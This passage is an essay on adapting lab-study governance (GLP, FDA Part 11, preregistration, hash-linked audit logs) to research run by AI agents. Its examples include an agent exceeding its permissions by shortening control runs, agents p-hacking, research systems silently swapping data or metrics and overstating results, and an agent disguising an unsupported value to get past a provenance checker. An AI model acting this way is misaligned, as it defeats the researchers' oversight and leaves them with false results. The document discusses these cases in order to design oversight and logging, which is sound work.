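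Finally, the researcher needs to see every record, including the code, the instructions given to the agents, the messages between them, and the runs that failed. Access should be direct, since an agent's summary may leave out an important restart. It should also be read-only, so that the researcher can't alter the evidence. Without these powers, a researcher could be blamed for a study they had no control over.

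### How many studies one person can direct

Suppose a researcher has 120 hours a month for directing studies. Each study takes three hours for planning, four for questions and the report, and ten minutes for checking each run. The researcher can direct ten 30-run confirmations a month, at 12 hours each, but only one 600-run study, which takes 107 hours. A company that ran a 30-run confirmation every night would need three responsible researchers.

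Better software helps the large studies most. If it cut the check to two minutes a run, one person could direct four of the 600-run studies a month instead of one, and 15 of the confirmations instead of ten. Even if checking took no time, the seven hours of planning and reporting per study would limit the researcher to 17 studies a month. Close supervision also takes a lot of time. The X-ray sessions averaged about 17 hours, so a researcher who attended throughout could manage seven a month, before any time for planning or review.

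These hours are guesses, and a company should replace them with its own figures. The master schedule would then show when someone has taken on too much. A researcher who signs 40 studies a month has three hours for each, which under these assumptions isn't enough even to plan the study and read the report.

### One person or several experts

A company could instead split the duty by expertise, with an engineer answering for the runs, a statistician for the analysis and a safety researcher for the conclusions. Each would sign only for work they understood. One reason to do this is that few people know all of these subjects well, and a signature on work the signer doesn't understand is likely to be a formality. Luthra and colleagues note that an autonomous X-ray experiment normally needs three experts. In their sessions, 59 to 68 percent of corrections involved at least two participants.

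But a mistake can lie outside what each expert is responsible for checking. In the running example, the engineer could truthfully confirm that all 30 runs for the winning variant finished, and the statistician could confirm that the calculation was correct for the scores supplied. Neither would have to ask whether the treated and control models trained for the same time. One person responsible for the whole comparison has a reason to ask, and no obvious colleague to leave the question to.

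I think the OECD arrangement for studies at several sites is the best available compromise. Specialists would sign for defined parts, and one responsible researcher would approve the protocol and the report and check how the parts fit together. The researcher would still lack the specialists' knowledge, but GLP study directors already depend on pathologists and chemists who know more than they do. Directors can question those experts, who have their own training records and answer for their own work.

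An agent could do a specialist's calculations, but it shouldn't hold the specialist's role. The OECD definition requires an individual, and if an agent held the role, the signer would again be relying on work that no qualified person had judged. If a company has nobody who can judge a particular part of the study, its report should name that part and describe the tests that the result depends on in place of a qualified person's judgment.

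## Approving a plan before the experiments run

The first of the study director's six duties concerns the protocol. The study starts when the director signs it, so the director must approve the plan before any experiments run. In a study run by AI agents, this order keeps a researcher from writing the plan to fit whatever succeeded overnight.

### What a protocol contains and who signs it

Section 58.120 of the FDA rule requires a protocol that sets out the study's objectives and all its methods. It lists twelve items to include where they apply. Some, such as the title, purpose, sponsor and test substances, identify the study. Others describe the animals, how staff will tell them apart, their diet, and the size and frequency of doses. The items most useful for machine learning are the experimental design, the measurements and how often staff will take them, the records to keep, and the proposed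 statistical methods. The design must include ways to control bias, such as assigning rats to groups at random. The protocol must also show the date the sponsor approved it and the study director's dated signature.

The OECD rules require slightly more than the American ones, according to FDA's *Protocol and Conduct*, a table comparing the two. The plan must give proposed start and end dates for the experiment and justify the choice of test system, and quality assurance staff must verify that it complies with GLP. The laboratory's management and the sponsor must also approve the plan if national law requires it.

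Section 58.120 does not require a protocol to name a main outcome or a threshold for success. Toxicity studies often don't need them, because they look for any sign of harm. But a test of whether a training method works needs both, because otherwise the agents could score the models in a dozen ways and report the most favorable result.

### Amendments and deviations

If the director of a two-year rat study decides in month six to add a blood test, the change is an amendment. The director writes down the change and the reason for it, signs and dates the document, and keeps it with the protocol. If a technician forgets to weigh the animals one Tuesday, that is a deviation, which nobody could have approved in advance. Under the OECD rules, the study director or principal investigator promptly describes, explains, acknowledges and dates the deviation, and keeps this record with the raw data.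 A later reader can then compare what the laboratory planned with what it did.

Part 58 deals with deviations from the protocol in several places rather than in a separate entry. The quality assurance unit must determine that nobody departed from the protocol without proper authorisation and documentation. The study director must authorise any departure from the laboratory's standard procedures, and staff must document it in the raw data. The final report must include all changes to the protocol and describe any circumstances that may have affected the quality of the data.

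In the running example, the agent caused a deviation when it shortened four control runs. If it had asked first and the researcher had signed the new schedule before the restart, the change would have been an amendment, though still a bad idea. Signing afterward can't turn the deviation into an amendment, so the researcher can either explain it in the report or rerun the four controls.

GLP requires a reason and a date for each amendment, but it doesn't forbid a director from changing the statistical method after seeing the data. An amendment made that late can be worth little, so an agent-run study should record whether anyone, including an agent, had seen scores before the researcher signed it.

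### Whether early commitment changes results

Researchers have studied two ways of committing to a plan outside GLP. In preregistration, the people running a study publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. A registry timestamps the plan, but usually nobody has to approve it. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers examine the plan, and the journal decides before anyone knows the results whether to publish the study. A GLP protocol also needs approval, but it stays in the laboratory's files and carries no promise of publication.

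The most striking evidence for registration comes from heart trials. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published since. Investigators had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. In 12 of the later trials, they found a significant benefit on another cardiovascular measure, which they might have presented as the main result if they had not already declared one.

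This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin found that later trials did not more often compare a new drug with an effective old one, which would have made a benefit harder to show. But promising new heart drugs may have become scarcer. And 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before the US trial registry opened in 2000, so investigators probably registered many of them partway through.

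Cancer trials don't show the same pattern. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, even after allowing for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship. One suggested explanation is that companies registered the trials they expected to succeed.

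Registration also does little if nobody compares the report with the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five endorsed guidelines that require authors to report the outcomes they planned and declare any changes. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies. Authors correctly reported 76 percent of the planned main outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and they added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs.

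The team counted a switched outcome as correct if the authors declared it, so these figures measure undisclosed changes. They don't measure how many of those changes made a treatment look better. Checking one trial took one to seven hours, which helps explain why editors and reviewers hadn't done it.

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared the first hypotheses of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary articles in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary articles. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, which would exaggerate the difference. The format also combines a fixed plan with a promise to publish, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Preregistration alone has a more mixed record in psychology.

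A company could copy the promise as well as the plan. Before the confirming runs start, its managers would write down what they will do if the variant fails and agree to keep the failure in the company's register of studies. The researcher would then have less reason to search for a success.

### How often a useless variant wins

Fixing the plan matters so much in the running example because the agents try 20 variants. Suppose none of them has any effect, and that each has a 5 percent chance of passing its test by luck. The chance that all 20 correctly fail is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

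1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent.

This assumes that the tests are independent, which is reasonable if each variant's 15 control runs have their own seeds. If all the variants shared one set of controls, their results would be positively correlated, and the chance of at least one false positive would be somewhat lower.

The protocol could state a correction for the number of tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by 20, so each variant has to pass at 0.25 percent. The chance of any false positive falls to 1 − 0.9975^20, or about 4.9 percent. Alternatively, the company could pick the best variant and test it alone in 30 fresh runs at the 5 percent level. If no variant works, the one it picks has a 5 percent chance of passing, regardless of how many variants it was chosen from.

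These two remedies differ in how often they detect a real effect. Suppose one of 20 variants raises the average score by one run-to-run standard deviation, and the other 19 do nothing. The approximate figures below are for one-sided t-tests with 15 treated and 15 control runs.

| Procedure | Any false positive, if no variant works | The real improvement passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tests at 5% | 64% | 85% |
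| 20 tests at 0.25% | 4.9% | 40% |
| Best variant, then 30 fresh runs at 5% | 5% | 67% |

In the last row, the real improvement has about a 79 percent chance of winning the first round and then an 85 percent chance of passing the second. Using 30 extra GPU-hours, the company is much more likely to find the improvement than with the correction.

The correction also works only if the protocol counts every test. If agents score each variant on three independent metrics and report the best, they have run 60 tests. The 0.25 percent threshold would then produce at least one false positive about 14 percent of the time.

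Agents search in this way when people ask them for a result. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for one compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 percent of the time. Independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce those rates after about 15 and 76 attempts. The request invited a search, so the rates may be lower with neutral instructions. Some agents corrected for multiple tests, but this did not solve the problem because they had chosen which tests to count after looking at the data.

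Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction for analyses that were not planned in advance. They rerun the agent many times on subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They divide its rate of choosing that analysis when the result looks favourable by its overall rate, then multiply the reported p-value by this ratio. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no effect.) If the ratio is 2, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. In their simulations, this correction brought false positives down to nearly 5 percent. The method requires repeated agent runs and assumes that the agent's way of choosing is stable. They note that specifying the whole analysis in advance would avoid the problem but remove much of the flexibility that makes agents useful. This loss of flexibility is a strong objection to fixing plans for exploratory work, but a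 much weaker one when the plan is for a 30-run confirmation.

These calculations don't account for the shortened controls, which could let a useless variant pass even the strictest test. To prevent that kind of error, the protocol has to state in advance how to handle a run that crashes.

### A protocol for the confirming study

A protocol for the 30-run confirmation could fit on two pages. The one below takes several items from a template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), which covers experiments with language models as the participants. The specific limits are examples.

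| Item | What the protocol states |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The winning variant gives a higher average score than the unchanged method |
| Metric and success rule | Average score on one named test after the last training step; success means passing a one-sided test at 5% and gaining at least two points |
| Data split | Exact training files, plus test questions that the exploratory agents have not seen |
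| Variants and seeds | One variant, 15 treated and 15 control runs, with new seeds drawn after approval |
| History | 20 variants and 600 runs came before this study |
| Stopping rule | Nobody sees scores until all 30 runs have finished or failed, and nobody adds runs |
| Crashes and exclusions | Restart once with the same settings and full training length; report a second crash as a failure; more than two failures make the study inconclusive |
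| Changes agents may make alone | Move a job to another machine, or retry after a hardware fault |
| Changes that need a signature | Training length, data, scoring code, exclusions or the success rule |

The plan's rule for declaring success needs particular care. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two coding agents analysed social science data, sometimes with instructions to favour results that matched the hypothesis. These instructions changed the agents' estimates little, but they led one agent to accept significance on either of two measures as support for the hypothesis in five of 20 runs instead of one. A protocol that fixed the calculation but not the rule for reaching a verdict would have allowed this.

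Naming the exact data and metric in the protocol guards against less obvious substitutions. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both sometimes used only part of the data they had received, or generated new data, without saying so in the final paper. They also sometimes replaced the metric the user had specified. Current agents are much more capable than those systems, but a program can easily check for such substitutions if the protocol names the files.

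The stopping rule matters because each check of the scores is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. If agents tested the variant after 5, 10 and 15 runs per group and stopped at the first success, the chance of a false positive would rise from 5 percent to about 10 percent.

The history line records how the hypothesis came about. Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and shows why with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number seen earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of model, wording and other choices, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have registered any of those combinations and reported its result accurately.

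A protocol can also be too vague to bind anyone. A researcher could follow a plan to "compare the variants on standard benchmarks and report the best" and still choose the benchmark, the metric and the excluded runs after the experiments have run. One way to test a plan is to give two colleagues the same invented scores and ask each to apply the plan and reach a verdict. If they disagree, the plan has left something open. Machine-learning researchers can go further and attach the finished analysis code, after testing it on invented scores.

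An agent can draft the whole plan. Gureckis's *Lab AI Policy* (2026) allows members of his laboratory to use AI to draft a preregistration, which then binds them as usual. The researcher still has to understand the plan before approving it, because an agent that will also run the experiment might write rules that are easy to satisfy.

### Proving that the plan came first

The company then needs evidence that nobody changed the protocol after seeing the results. It can compute a hash of the protocol file, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character, and have a service outside the researcher's control record the hash and the time. Anyone who later receives the protocol can recompute the hash and confirm that this exact version existed at the recorded time. The company doesn't have to publish the protocol to do this.

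The software that assigns jobs to GPUs can require an approved plan before an experiment runs. Each job would carry the hash of its protocol, and the software would release the 30 GPU-hours only after finding a matching protocol with the researcher's signature. An amendment would create a new version with its own hash, the reason for the change and a link to the old version. Runs already under way would stay under the version they started with. The same software could compare each job's settings with the plan in seconds, instead of the hours that Goldacre and colleagues spent on each trial.

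A time stamp on a plan proves less when experiments are cheap, because a researcher can run many of them and then register the one that worked. Only an automatic register of runs would reveal that search. The economist John Horton and others have objected that there is little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a good result, so researchers need the restraint of preregistration more.

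Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers who use a language model to label data register their procedure and a list of eligible model families, then run the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested this by running 11 configurations on 20 models in two tasks where they knew there was no effect. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 73.9 percent of cases in one task and 72.7 percent in the other.

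Some of that protection may reflect luck that didn't repeat. In the second task, the models judged which of two days' food had fewer calories for 100 pairs of days, and the team counted a false effect if at least 53 percent of answers favoured the later day. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold about 31 percent of the time. A company, though, benefits from exposing luck as well as manipulation. It could register its winning variant and confirm it on the next base model it trains, which would also test whether the improvement carries over. But a failure would be ambiguous, because a method that really helped the old model might not help the new one. Drawing new seeds after approval is quicker and tests only whether the original result was luck.

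### When agents revise their plans every hour

During exploration, agents may change their hypotheses many times in a night. If 20 agents each revised their plans hourly for six hours, the researcher would have 120 amendments to sign, and would either delay the work or sign the amendments without reading them. So the company needs to approve something that changes less often.

For short studies, the OECD rules let a laboratory use one general plan with a brief supplement for each study. A company could similarly approve a general plan for comparing training methods once, then ask the researcher to sign a supplement for each comparison naming the variant, data and success rule. Vaccaro's template also allows a plan to include rules for changing the experiment. For example, researchers might state that they will use harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90 percent. An agent that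 applies such a rule is following the plan, so nobody has to sign an amendment.

Some research systems already divide the work into units that a person could approve. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a lead agent tests a single hypothesis without supervision in each "hypothesis branch", and scientists intervene between branches. The researcher in the running example could approve a budget for each branch and let agents change the details within it.

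The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, published in July in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026), gives such branches a formal record. It is software that an agent uses alongside its ordinary research tools, and it is not a protocol in the GLP sense, because nobody approves a plan. The agent enters each hypothesis in a registry with a testable prediction, the probability it assigns to the hypothesis, and its reasons. After a test, it attaches the result, says whether the evidence supports the hypothesis, and states a new probability. For computational results, the agent must also certify that the method and result are trustworthy. Without that certification, the registry keeps the result but leaves the probability unchanged.

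The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or above, and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. It can shelve one it can't test further, giving a reason. It can refine a hypothesis or merge several, but only after testing the originals or reaching a verdict on them. The registry adds each step to a hash-linked log and never overwrites earlier entries. In one case, the agent proposed a hypothesis at 0.35 and marked it refuted after new evidence lowered the probability to 0.16.

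Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the system on three problems in materials science. In each, the agent had to find which crystal structures a fixed machine-learning model of atomic forces favored for a family of compounds, and explain the pattern. With GPT-5.5, the agent generated between 10 and 20 hypotheses per problem and settled or set aside every one. Each time, it ended with a general rule, which it assigned a probability of at least 0.90 and checked by predicting structures for compounds it had not yet examined.

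They also compared it with an agent that planned, acted and replanned without the registry, running each agent three times. The agent without the registry spent 83 percent of its classified research steps on tests and none on explicit changes of belief. The agent with the registry regularly moved from evidence to a revised probability and then to a verdict. This difference is partly due to the setup, because only the agent with the registry had a tool for recording its beliefs. The comparison looked at how the agents worked and did not assess which one reached better answers.

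Weaker models used the registry less fully. In three runs each on one problem, GPT-5.5 averaged 14.7 hypotheses, GPT-5.4-mini 6.7 and GPT-4.1 4.0. GPT-5.4-mini left 36 percent of its hypotheses unresolved, and one GPT-4.1 run proposed three hypotheses but attached no evidence to them.

In the running example, agents could enter all 20 variants in such a registry and revise them freely overnight. The researcher would then choose one, sign its protocol and release the computing time for the confirmation run. The registry would fill in the history line automatically, including the variants that failed. Its rules don't stop an agent from running a test first and then proposing a hypothesis that fits the result, so someone still has to check the entries against the cluster's log.

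The main weakness is that the agent judges its own evidence. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was refuted, and Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested its favoured hypotheses hard enough. They suggest adding automatic checks or a separate agent to review the evidence. Without one of these, an agent could follow the registry's rules and still certify the comparison with the four shortened controls as sound, raise its probability for the variant to 0.9 and mark it as supported.

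## Recording what people and agents did

When an agent can certify its own comparison as sound, the researcher needs a record of the experiment that doesn't depend on the agent's account. Toxicology laboratories had a simpler version of this problem, because the technician who weighed the rats also wrote down the weights. GLP and Part 11 address it with rules on how people enter and correct data, and on who can alter the record afterwards.

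### What the two rules require

Section 58.130(e) of the GLP regulation requires staff to record data directly, promptly and legibly in ink, date each entry on the day they make it, and sign or initial it. Anyone who changes an entry must leave the original readable, give a reason, and date and sign the change. When an instrument enters data automatically, such as a balance that sends a rat's weight straight to a computer, the laboratory must identify the person responsible for the input when the data are entered. Anyone who later changes those data must keep the original value visible and record the reason, the date and who is responsible for the change.

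Section 11.10 of Part 11 sets out how a computer system should protect electronic records. FDA requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record when operators create, modify or delete records. Changes must not obscure earlier information, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record it describes. Only authorised people may use the system, and it must check whether they may perform a particular operation, such as altering a record. The company must validate the system, including its ability to detect invalid or altered records, and must be able to give an inspector complete, readable copies of the records.

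The FDA has not enforced Part 11's audit-trail and validation clauses as written since 2003, but they are still a good specification for a log of agents' work. They omit one requirement found in section 58.130(e), that the reason for a change be recorded. A log that met only Part 11 could show that an agent shortened the training of four control runs, but not why.

The word "independently" matters a great deal when agents do the work, because an agent that writes its own log can leave entries out. The software that launches jobs and passes on tool calls should therefore write the log, and the agents should have no permission to edit it.

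Part 11 also distinguishes closed systems from open ones. A system is closed if the people responsible for the content of its records control who can use it, as when a company runs everything on its own cluster. If an outside supplier controls access to the logs, the system is open, and the company may also need encryption and digital signatures to protect records in transit.

### ALCOA when an agent does the work

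The FDA expects data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA), and agents make all five harder to achieve.

Data are attributable if a reader can tell who produced them. If 20 agents share one account, a reader can't tell from the log which one shortened the control runs. Data are legible if people can read them, both now and years later. Each of the 1.2 million events in the running example may be clear, but at ten seconds each they would take a person about 3,300 hours to read.

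Contemporaneous records are made at the time of the work. Software records single events this way well, provided that the clocks on the cluster's 100 machines agree. A summary that an agent writes the next morning is less reliable. It reads like a laboratory notebook, but the agent wrote it afterwards from what was still in its working memory, which may no longer have included a crash at 2 a.m.

An original record is the first recording of an observation, and inspectors also accept a true copy. The scoring program's output file is the original, not an agent's table of rounded scores. Agents can accidentally destroy originals. *DREAMS* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) tested several agent systems on a materials simulation and found that the agents in one of them repeated calculations and overwrote intermediate files. In the running example, a restarted job that saves to the same folder could erase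 the only evidence of the crash.

Accuracy, the last criterion, means that the record matches what happened. A record can be inaccurate even if nobody falsified it. In the X-ray experiment at Brookhaven, the lead agent confirmed a step of 0.01 millimetres while the instrument kept measuring on a coarser grid.

### Who authorised the agent

Both rules call for a responsible individual, but an agent normally works under a service account, which belongs to software. If the company logged everything the agents do under the researcher's name, the record would wrongly show that the researcher restarted four control runs at 5:21 a.m., when the researcher was asleep. If it logged only the service account, the record would be accurate but would not identify anyone who could answer for the restarts.

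The log should name the agent that did the work and the person who authorised it. GLP's rule for automated data is a partial precedent. When a balance produces a number, the laboratory names the person responsible for entering it. But an agent, unlike a balance, can decide what to measure, so the company also has to record what the person allowed it to do.

A delegation record can hold this information. The responsible researcher would sign one for each agent before work starts.

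| Field | Example for one agent |
|---|---|
| Study | Comparison of 20 training methods, with the hash of the approved plan |
| Authorised by | The responsible researcher, from a personal account |
| Agent | Runner 7, with a service account that no other agent uses |
| Model and instructions | Exact model version, and a hash of the agent's standing instructions |
| Permitted | Start the listed jobs; restart a crashed job with the same settings |
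| Not permitted | Change training length, data or scoring code; edit logs; create other agents |
| Period | Midnight to 6 a.m. on one date |

Every action in the log then carries the number of the delegation it falls under. If no delegation covers an action, the software should hold it or mark it as unauthorised, and should never enter the researcher's name in place of the missing number. Each helper that an agent creates needs its own delegation, linked to the creating agent's and no broader.

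A change of model requires a new record, because the researcher authorised a particular version. Suppliers can change a hosted model without telling the user, so the log should also store the version the supplier reports with each response, though this is reliable only if the supplier is honest. A delegation that permits everything would authorise every action but show almost nothing about what the researcher intended.

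### The raw data of an agent-run study

Under Part 58's definition of raw data, the records to keep for the 600 runs would include the following.

| Record | What to keep | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Full text, model version and sampling settings | What people asked for and what the agent proposed |
| Code | The commit (the identifier of an exact saved version), plus any unsaved edits | Which calculation ran |
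| Data | The training and test files, with a hash of each | Whether treated and control models saw the same data |
| Seeds | Every seed in every run | Whether a rerun gives the same score |
| Environment | Software versions, system settings and type of GPU | Why the same code might give a different score |
| Tool calls | Inputs, outputs and error messages | What the agent did between prompt and result |
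| Failed and discarded runs | The same records as for successful runs, plus the reason for discarding them | What the report leaves out |

It is easy to forget to record the environment a program runs in. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) re-ran programs written by several AI research systems. One program tuned its own parameters only when a particular system setting was on, so the same code scored 26.26 with the setting on and 22.34 with it off. Five of the 15 programs from another system crashed because they needed helper files that nobody had stored with them.

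Discarded runs need deliberate protection because they tend to go missing from a tidy archive. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose that a system log each rejection as a separate event. When an agent drops a run from its list of candidates, the system adds an entry to the log. Readers can then look up everything the agents rejected, including failed replications.

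An agent's interim notes are a harder case than a pathologist's, because nobody can re-examine an agent's decision the way a second pathologist can re-examine a slide. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that rerunning the same steps doesn't recover the original choices, because the model may choose differently. So a company should keep the notes that led to a decision, such as the messages before a restart. It has less need to keep an agent's running commentary on a training job, because the job's output files contain the same facts.

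Limited storage is a weak reason to keep fewer records. If including prompts and responses raised the average event's size from one kilobyte to 20, the night's log would take up 24 gigabytes. Saved copies of the models may take up far more, so a company could reasonably keep only the final copy of each model.

### One log entry

Suppose one of the four control runs crashes shortly after 5:20 a.m. A full run takes an hour, and the agent is trying to finish by six. The log entry for the restart could look like this.

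| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Event and time | 1,070,412 at 05:21:07 | Log server |
| Run | Variant 14, control run 9 | Job scheduler |
| Performed by | Runner 7, with its model version | Job scheduler |
| Authorised by | Delegation 31, signed by the responsible researcher | Job scheduler |
| Action | Restart after a crash | Job scheduler |
| Previous value | 10,000 training steps | Job scheduler |
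| New value | 6,000 training steps | Job scheduler |
| Permission check | Restart permitted; change of training length not permitted | Job scheduler |
| Reason given | Shortened so that the run finishes by 06:00 | Agent |
| Code, data, environment, seed | Unchanged, with the identifier of each | Job scheduler |
| Related events | Crash report 1,069,280; agent's prompt and response 1,069,301 and 1,070,405 | Job scheduler |
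| Hashes | Hash of the previous entry; hash of this entry | Log server |

The entry keeps the old value next to the new one, as both rules require, and includes a reason for the change, as GLP requires. The agent writes only the reason, and software that it can't edit records everything else, so a reader who distrusts the reason can still see that the run lost 40 percent of its training.

In this example the scheduler flags the breach but starts the job anyway. The same check could have held the job until morning. Even without a hold, the researcher could find all four restarts in seconds by searching the log for failed permission checks.

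### Linking the entries with hashes

Someone with administrator access could still change 6,000 to 10,000 afterwards. A hash-linked log makes such a change detectable. It uses the same kind of hash as the time-stamped protocol and works as follows:

1. The log server writes the first entry, adds a fixed starting value, and computes the hash of the two together.
2. It writes the second entry, adds the first hash, and computes a new hash from both.
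3. It repeats this for every later entry. If *e* is the text of entry *n* and *H* is the hash function, then hash(*n*) = *H*(hash(*n* − 1), *e*).
4. At set intervals, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the team's control, who stores it with the time.
5. To check the log, a reader recomputes every hash from the beginning and compares the results with the copies stored outside.

If an administrator edits an entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Deleting or reordering entries also breaks the chain. Because the log is append-only, someone who finds a mistake leaves the old entry unchanged and adds a new one that refers to it, much as a technician would cross out a figure and initial the correction.

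Without the outside copies in step 4, the administrator could edit the entry and recompute all the later hashes in a few seconds on an ordinary computer. The running example produces about 200,000 events an hour, so if the server sends a hash out every hour, someone could rewrite up to that many recent entries without detection. Sending one every minute reduces the number to about 3,300.

A chain that matches the outside copies therefore proves that nobody altered, removed or reordered an entry after the server sent out a hash covering it. Entries written since the last hash went out aren't protected. The chain can't restore a deleted log, so the company also needs a second copy of the log. The chain also doesn't prove that an entry was true when the server wrote it, that the server's clock was right, or that the log includes everything that happened. If the scheduler had recorded 10,000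 steps for a run that stopped at 6,000, the chain would preserve the error.

A hash also doesn't identify the machine that wrote the log. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, proposes that the machine sign its records with a secret key bound to its hardware, so that a copy of the software running elsewhere can't produce the same signature. The proposal concerns companies that make DNA to order, which can't easily tell whether a customer designed a sequence for a safe purpose. They could check a signed history of the design that covers every tool the customer used.

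Berke and colleagues consider the technology mature. They expect the main difficulties to be that no organisation exists to run the shared system, that keeping the records would burden some researchers much more than others, and that few institutions have the capacity to review them. A single company can solve the first problem by assigning someone to run the system. It would still have the problem of reviewing the records, since signed logs are of little use if nobody examines them.

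### Tracing a result to its source

A log lists events in order, but a reader also needs to know how those events are linked to trace a number in the report to its source. Some early automated laboratories routinely recorded these links. Ding and colleagues note that the "Robot Scientist" programme, which ran its own yeast genetics experiments two decades ago, logged its hypotheses and provenance in machine-readable form.

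The usual format for these records today is PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. It describes data as entities, processes as activities, and the people or software responsible as agents, with links such as "used" and "generated" between them. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to language models. Programmers mark each tool that an AI agent can call, and the software then records the tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the language model records the prompt, the response and the model's settings. These records go into the same graph as those of ordinary computing tasks.

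Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a simulated workflow for controlling a metal 3D printer, where an agent chose settings for each layer and each choice affected the next. A user could trace a faulty decision back to the prompt and sensor data behind it, and forward to the layers it affected. The evaluation used a set of example queries, which showed that users can trace these links with the graph but did not measure how often they would find real errors. For attribution, the first version recorded only an agent's identifier and name. The format can link a person to a whole campaign of work, but a company would have to add its own record of delegation.

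A graph can record every action an agent took even when the agent's conclusion is wrong. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case in which an earlier research system, The AI Scientist, tried to reduce the computation needed for training while maintaining accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but required more computation. In its paper, the system still claimed to have improved training efficiency and gave accuracy as the main evidence.

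Several groups have therefore made each claim a record. In the scheme of Yin and colleagues, if a draft states that a method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, software extracts that sentence, links it to the matching row of the experiment log, and stores the result of comparing the two. If the log shows a smaller gain, the software labels the claim "unsupported" and records both numbers. The old claim stays on record after a correction. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a system, XCIENTIST, that classifies claims as supported, drifted or unverifiable. When the evidence about one component is weak, XCIENTIST can limit the conclusion to the complete system under study. In the running example, it might report that the variant as a whole helped, without crediting one of its parts.

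Google's Science One, which Meng and colleagues call ScientistOne, makes these links while it writes. Meng and Pfister (2026) explain in *Science One Framework* that the scoring program's outputs go into a read-only record. The writing agent then tags each sentence that contains a number with a line of the experimental log, and a checker compares the number with that line. Across 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers matched. Meng and colleagues found at most four real errors among the 12 failures. Most were false alarms, such as a GPU's memory size that the checker mistook for a result.

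That is a good result for a narrow test. The checker accepted differences of up to 5 percent, which is a wide margin when the improvement is small. If a control model scores 50 and the treated model 52, a report of 54 would pass even though it doubles the improvement. Science One also removes the tags from the finished paper, so a company that copied the method should archive the tagged version. A number can be correctly linked to the log even when the paper misdescribes how the agents obtained it. One of the 15 papers described a search guided by a language model, but the submitted code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one.

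### Checking values before agents use them

DREAMS goes further than the other systems because it can stop a calculation whose inputs have no proper source. Its agents run density functional theory calculations, which compute the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. Each tool's output goes into an append-only registry under a permanent identifier. To use a value in a later step, an agent must cite that identifier and justify the choice. Software first checks that the source exists and that the value matches. Language models then check whether each setting suits its purpose and is consistent with the others, and the tool runs only if every check passes.

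In one study, the agents needed to choose an energy cutoff, which controls how precise the calculation is. Their tests went up to 80 units without reaching a stable answer, so the selection tool did not recommend a value. An agent then tried to register 80 by passing it through a formula that returned its input unchanged. The checker rejected this, so the agent tried multiplying 80 by 1.0. The checker rejected that too and labeled it "value laundering". The agents were allowed to use 80 provisionally, but eventually had to run more tests, which gave a cutoff of 95.

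An ordinary provenance graph would have accepted the multiplication, since the agent did perform it and the output was 80. During development, Wang and colleagues had seen an agent add zero to an unsupported value to get it into the record.

They also compared the system with and without these checks, in at least three runs each. Without them, the agents attempted all 26 essential steps but succeeded at only 81 percent of them. Their final answer was still within 0.2 percent of a human expert's, partly because errors in different calculations cancelled out. With the checks, every step succeeded and the answer was within 0.1 percent, but the system used about 13 times as many input tokens (the units of text that a model reads). So the company would be paying for evidence that the agents had reached the answer correctly, since the answer itself would be nearly the same. That is probably worth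 the money for a 30-run confirmation but not for a night of exploration.

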